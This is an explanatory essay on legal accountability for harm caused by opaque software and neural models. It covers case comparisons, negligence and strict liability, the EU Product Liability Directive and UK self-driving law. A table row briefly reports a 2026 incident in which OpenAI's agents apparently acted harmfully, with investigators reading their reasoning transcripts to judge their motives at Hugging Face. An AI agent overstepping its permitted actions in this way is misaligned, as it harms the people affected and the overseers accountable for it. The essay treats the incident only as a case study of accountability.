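| Case | What investigators could inspect | Who answered, and in which sense | Did the outcome depend on reading the software's reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Company and regulatory documents, testimony, the machine's behaviour | AECL: corrections ordered by a regulator, and settlements. No court ruling on blame | Mostly no. Hospital staff reproduced the main fault by experiment |
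| Bookout v. Toyota, 2013 | Source code, under strict secrecy; tyre marks; the driver's testimony | Toyota: liability and a finding of reckless disregard, then a settlement | Yes, in large part |
| Post Office Horizon, prosecutions 1999–2015 | Defendants: very little. Later courts and the Inquiry: error logs, internal documents, witnesses | First subpostmasters, through criminal convictions; later the Post Office and Fujitsu, through findings of fault. The Post Office has also paid compensation | No. Records of known errors were enough |
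| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | Logs, video, design decisions, company procedures | Operator: a criminal conviction. Uber: a finding that it contributed, and a settlement | No, as far as the trained models are concerned |
| Benavides v. Tesla, verdict 2025 | Crash data, design and marketing decisions, the driver's testimony | Driver 67% and Tesla 33% responsible; punitive damages against Tesla, under appeal | No |
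| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Hugging Face: transcripts with written reasoning, on OpenAI's terms. Medicare: company testimony and a government review | OpenAI: explanations and apologies, no legal penalty reported in Australia | Partly for the agents' motives at Hugging Face; no for the company's failures |

Reading the software's logic was central to the outcome only in Bookout, and even there the jury needed tyre marks to connect a possible fault with the crash. In the other cases, people assigned responsibility mainly according to what organisations had decided, known and told others.

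Six cases can't show how often this happens. These became famous because someone eventually connected the harm with software. If opaque software caused a hundred serious failures and investigators recognised only five, all five would look traceable, and a study of famous cases would miss the other 95. Horizon could easily have been among the missed cases, because for years the official explanation for its errors was theft.

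The cases also differ in too many ways to attribute their outcomes to the kind of software involved. They come from four countries and four decades, and the family of a dead motorist has different legal remedies from a government whose website was breached. Toyota and Uber settled claims that a court might have decided either way. None of the six cases involves a program written by a neural model.

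The Horizon case alone shows that readable code is not enough to produce accountability. People had written the program, others could read it, and some of them knew that it made mistakes. This did not help Seema Misra, because the people who had the evidence did not have to show it to her.

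## What must be shown under liability law?

Misra was defending herself against a criminal charge, but people who sue a company over its software face a similar difficulty, because they have to prove their case and the company usually has the evidence. They must prove carelessness under negligence law or a defect under strict product liability.

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking hits a broken-down van at 20 m/s in daylight and injures the woman inside. The car's log shows that the camera had a clear view of the van for four seconds, but the neural obstacle detector never reported it. The carmaker's engineers can't explain why. The woman could sue the driver, who was looking at his phone, and would probably win. But that would leave the carmaker's part in the crash unexamined, so she sues the carmaker as well.

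### Proving carelessness

Whether the carmaker breached its duty of care depends on what precautions a reasonable carmaker would have taken. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Suppose the carmaker never checked the labels on its training images, some of which marked vans as empty road. Checking them would have cost €4 million a year. The detector's misses injure 200 people a year, with an average loss of €300,000 each. With correct labels, it would have injured only 120. Checking would therefore have prevented 80 injuries and €24 million in losses a year, six times the cost of checking, so the carmaker was careless. An expert could establish this from the training data and a series of tests, without reading the detector's weights.

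Opacity causes more trouble when the woman has to prove causation. She must show that she would probably have escaped injury if the carmaker had checked the labels, but nobody can tell whether she is one of the 80 people who would have. The chance that she is one of them is 40%, and civil courts generally require more than 50%. (English courts have relaxed this rule for some asbestos victims, but only as an exception.) She loses, as would each of the other 199, so the carmaker pays nothing for the €24 million of harm that its carelessness causes each year.

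Her claim might still succeed with evidence from an experiment. Her expert could correct the labels, retrain the detector and show it the images from the crash. He would have to repeat this several times because training varies from run to run. If seven of ten retrained detectors spotted the van in time, that would be good evidence that the wrong labels caused the miss, even though nobody had explained the original detector. But he would need the carmaker's training data and records, and someone would have to pay for the computing.

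Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. In 1863, an English court allowed a man to recover damages after a barrel of flour fell on him from a warehouse window. He couldn't show why it fell, but the court reasoned that barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless someone is careless. A single miss by an obstacle detector is much weaker evidence of carelessness, because even a very careful carmaker's detector will miss some vans.

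### Proving a defect

In a strict liability claim, the woman has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. She doesn't have to connect the miss with the labels or with anything else the carmaker did wrong, which is the step at which her negligence claim failed.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives two reasons for strict liability, quoted in Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law To Cover Harms* (2026): manufacturers can absorb losses better than individual consumers, through insurance or slightly higher prices, and injured people can prove their claims more easily. Britain has had strict liability for defective products since the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but the Law Commission's *Product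 liability* notes that claimants may still face "significant evidential hurdles", particularly in complex technical cases.

One of those hurdles is the meaning of "defective". Under European and British law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The carmaker will say that no detector is perfect and that its detector misses only one broken-down vehicle in 100,000, which is better than human drivers manage. If the court judges the detector by its overall record, the woman has to show that this rate is too high, and she will need the carmaker's test results to do so. If the court considers only what happened on the day, her case is simpler, because most people would expect a car with automatic braking to detect a van that was in plain view for four seconds.

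Once the court accepts that the miss was a defect, causation is straightforward. At 20 m/s, the car covered 80 m while the van was in view, and the written braking rule needs 63.3 m. A detector that reported the van within the first 0.8 seconds would therefore have prevented the crash. The woman doesn't need to know why this detector failed to report it in time.

### What the new European rules add

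The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and makes software a product, whether it is part of a car or sold by itself. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Older products remain under the old rules, so two identical cars sold a week apart could fall under different laws.

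Under the Directive, a court must consider any failure of a safety product to prevent the damage it is meant to prevent. This helps the woman, because automatic emergency braking is meant to prevent crashes. But the court must weigh that failure along with all the other circumstances, so not every failure is a defect.

Under the Directive, if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can also order the carmaker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. According to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, this may include design records, test materials and monitoring data. The court can also require the carmaker to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters because the raw data may be several terabytes of images. If the carmaker fails to disclose the required evidence, the court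 will presume that its product was defective.

Courts must also presume a defect in some other situations, such as an obvious malfunction during ordinary use. The woman will argue that missing a van is such a malfunction, and the carmaker will answer that occasional misses are normal for the detector.

If she fails on that point, she can rely on a presumption meant for complicated products. It applies if, even after disclosure, she faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or its causal link to her injury, particularly because of technical complexity. She then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. Under the Directive's preamble, someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain the system's characteristics or why they make causation hard to prove.

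To show that a defect is likely, her expert could alter the images from the crash by changing the van's colour or moving it slightly. If the detector also misses most of the altered vans, it probably has a blind spot for vans like hers. If it finds nearly all of them, the miss looks more like a rare accident and her case is weaker.

The carmaker may rebut any of these presumptions, but it doesn't know the detector's reasoning either, so it would need other evidence, such as a photograph of mud on the camera. The woman lost her negligence claim because nobody could explain the miss, but once the presumption applies, the carmaker loses for that same reason. This seems fairer, because the carmaker chose to use a detector whose reasoning nobody could follow, and it could have kept better logs or tested more widely.

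### Excuses that no longer work, and one that might

The manufacturer of Matthias's lift could argue that the lift had changed its own parameters since installation. Under the Directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence isn't available if the defect is due to software the manufacturer still controls, which includes software it can update. Courts must also take into account a product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer that can still update its lifts therefore can't use this defence for a defect that came from what the lifts learned after the sale.

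The people in Jonathan Bartlett's imaginary crash could each blame somebody else. Under the new rules, the carmaker and the supplier are both liable for a defective component that the carmaker built into the car. The woman can claim the full amount from either, and nothing in their contract can reduce what they owe her. If the carmaker pays, it can try to recover the money from the supplier, unless the supplier is a small software company and their contract rules this out. The driver's inattention doesn't reduce what the carmaker owes her either, unlike in the Tesla case, where the jury divided fault by percentage.

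One remaining excuse is the development risk defence, which frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The carmaker might argue that nobody could have known the detector would miss this van. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in 1995, after a mineral water bottle exploded. The industry knew that reused bottles could have hairline cracks, so it didn't matter that no inspection could find every one. Carmakers likewise know that detectors miss some vans. A court might distinguish the two cases, because the bottle was a faulty copy of a good design while every copy of the detector has the same weights. But identical weights make the detector's fault easier to discover, since engineers can test any copy.

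Countries may abolish this defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) lists nine that have kept it in their laws or drafts, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft leaves it out.

Under the new rules, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. April, who was rejected by a biased hiring system, would have to rely on other law, such as discrimination law. Legal 500 points out that bare source code is also not a product. If a language model had written a faulty braking function, the woman could sue the carmaker that put it in the car, but it is doubtful whether she could sue the model's developer by treating the code as a defective component.

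### Which countries have adopted the rules?

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished and 12 other states had drafts. Seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counts only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but Reed Smith gives the date and number of Lithuania's Act. Germany published its law on 27 October, bringing the number of states that had finished to at least four. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that a government bill in Austria had still not reached parliament by 4 December.

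These delays matter because an individual generally can't enforce a directive against a private company. If the crash happened in a country without a new law, its courts would apply the old rules, interpreting them in line with the Directive as far as they could.

The national laws also differ. Finland's and Sweden's drafts drop the requirement that a claimant's difficulty be "excessive" before the presumption applies. This would help the woman, but Reed Smith notes that the Directive doesn't expressly allow the change, so courts may have to decide whether it is valid.

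Germany's law is the most detailed about how outsiders can examine software. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that courts can order disclosure from the defendant and from third parties, such as suppliers and regulators. To protect trade secrets, a court can appoint an independent expert to examine source code, training data or development documents. At first, only the other side's lawyers can see this evidence, and the court then decides how much of the expert's report to admit. The experts in *Bookout* had to work under similar secrecy to read Toyota's code.

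A supplier that isn't a defendant can refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and its refusal creates no presumption of a defect. If the detector's supplier holds the training data, the woman may do better to sue the supplier as well, because the presumption would then apply if it disobeyed a disclosure order.

### When the claim depends on fault

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes it as a set of common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for damage caused by AI. The proposal addressed the step where the woman's negligence claim failed. A court could have presumed that the carmaker's fault caused the detector's output if she had shown that the carmaker was at fault, that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output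 led to her injury. A 40% chance might well have counted as reasonably likely.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People with fault-based claims therefore still depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof. In Britain, a draft legal statement on AI covers fault-based claims for economic harm. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* reports that the statement applies professional negligence law to professionals who use AI, and considers product liability for physical harm.

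California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The carmaker could accept that it is responsible for the detector and still argue that there is only a 40% chance that correct labels would have protected the woman. It could also recast the barred defense as a claim that nobody could have foreseen the failure. Whether that claim succeeds would depend largely on how specific a failure California's courts expect a company to foresee.

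### Naming someone before the accident

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns some responsibility in advance. Before a car can legally operate as a self-driving car on British roads, a company must accept the role of "authorised self-driving entity" and satisfy the government that it is reputable, financially sound and competent. The company must then ensure that the car keeps meeting the legal standard for self-driving. The Act's safety principles must be designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for most offences arising from how it drives. The company can be fined or lose its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds safety information from them.

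The Act doesn't cover the car in our example, because its driver was still supposed to be driving. If the same detector had been part of an authorised self-driving car, the woman would have had a much easier claim. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer has to pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. She would have to show that the car caused the crash, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the carmaker, facing the same problems of proof but with more money and expertise than she has. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

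For other products, the Law Commission proposes to make software and AI systems subject to strict liability and to create a special procedure for cases where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026), a defendant in such a case could either accept the alleged defect and pay damages starting at 50% of the usual amount, or try to rebut a presumption that the product was defective. Leaving aside legal costs and adjustments to the 50%, accepting is cheaper unless the defendant has a better than even chance of rebutting the presumption. A carmaker that can't explain its detector would often accept, and the woman would then receive about half her loss and no explanation. These proposals are not yet law, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

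### Keeping the evidence

A right to disclosure is of little use if the company has kept no records. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market. An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Cars are largely exempt because the Act leaves them to separate vehicle safety legislation.

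The six-month minimum for keeping logs is much shorter than the time product liability law gives people to sue, which is three years from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Suppose an AI-controlled medical device injures a patient, and he learns a year later that its software may have been responsible. By then the manufacturer may have legally deleted the log. A court can order it to disclose only what it still has, so failing to produce the deleted log would not count as refusing to disclose it. Logs also contain only what somebody decided to record. If a log contained the detector's outputs but not the camera images, it would show that the detector missed the van, but the woman's expert couldn't use it to rerun the crash.

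### Is it enough that somebody pays?

Supporters of strict liability think it makes companies more careful even when nobody can explain a failure. The carmaker with the unchecked labels paid nothing under negligence law. If it had to compensate all 200 victims, it would pay €60 million a year. Spending €4 million on checking the labels could reduce that bill to €36 million, saving €20 million overall. No court has to identify the labels as the problem, because the carmaker now has a good reason to do so itself. Nissenbaum supported strict liability for similar reasons.

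This argument assumes that victims know whom to sue and that most of them succeed. If only one in ten succeeded, checking the labels would save the carmaker €2.4 million in compensation, less than the check costs. For years, Horizon's victims couldn't show that software was responsible for their losses, and people harmed by a neural model may not know that one was involved. Strict liability therefore depends on being able to trace harm to a product, though not on an explanation of the product's reasoning.

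Critics object that a payment can decide who bears the loss without establishing who was at fault or what needs fixing. If the carmaker settles with the woman, nobody outside the company may learn about the labels, and a competitor that buys images from the same source may repeat the mistake. Freeman and colleagues note that the new rules require final judgments from higher courts to be published, but this doesn't help when a case never reaches such a judgment.

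Product liability also faces economic objections. In 2010, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that it may not be worth its cost for widely sold products, because regulation and the fear of losing customers already make manufacturers careful, and legal expenses are very high. Strict liability can also discourage a useful safety feature, because a carmaker that fits an optional detector may have to pay when the detector misses a van, while one that leaves it out can usually expect the driver to pay.

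In Germany, much of the dispute was about disclosure. At a parliamentary hearing reported in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry said the draft law lacked safeguards for trade secrets and could make products more expensive. Felix Methmann, of the federation of consumer organisations, wanted people to have a right to evidence before they sued. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little need for this, because he expected companies with favourable evidence to reveal it voluntarily to discourage hopeless claims. That is plausible, but companies have an incentive to withhold unfavourable evidence, which other people most need to see.

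The UK's approach to self-driving cars separates compensation from finding out what went wrong. The insurer pays the victim, and inspectors appointed under the Automated Vehicles Act can investigate the accident to reduce future risks. They do not decide blame or liability. Inspectors could examine the labels even if the insurer had already paid the woman in full. They might still be unable to say why the detector missed her van, but other carmakers would know to check their own labels.
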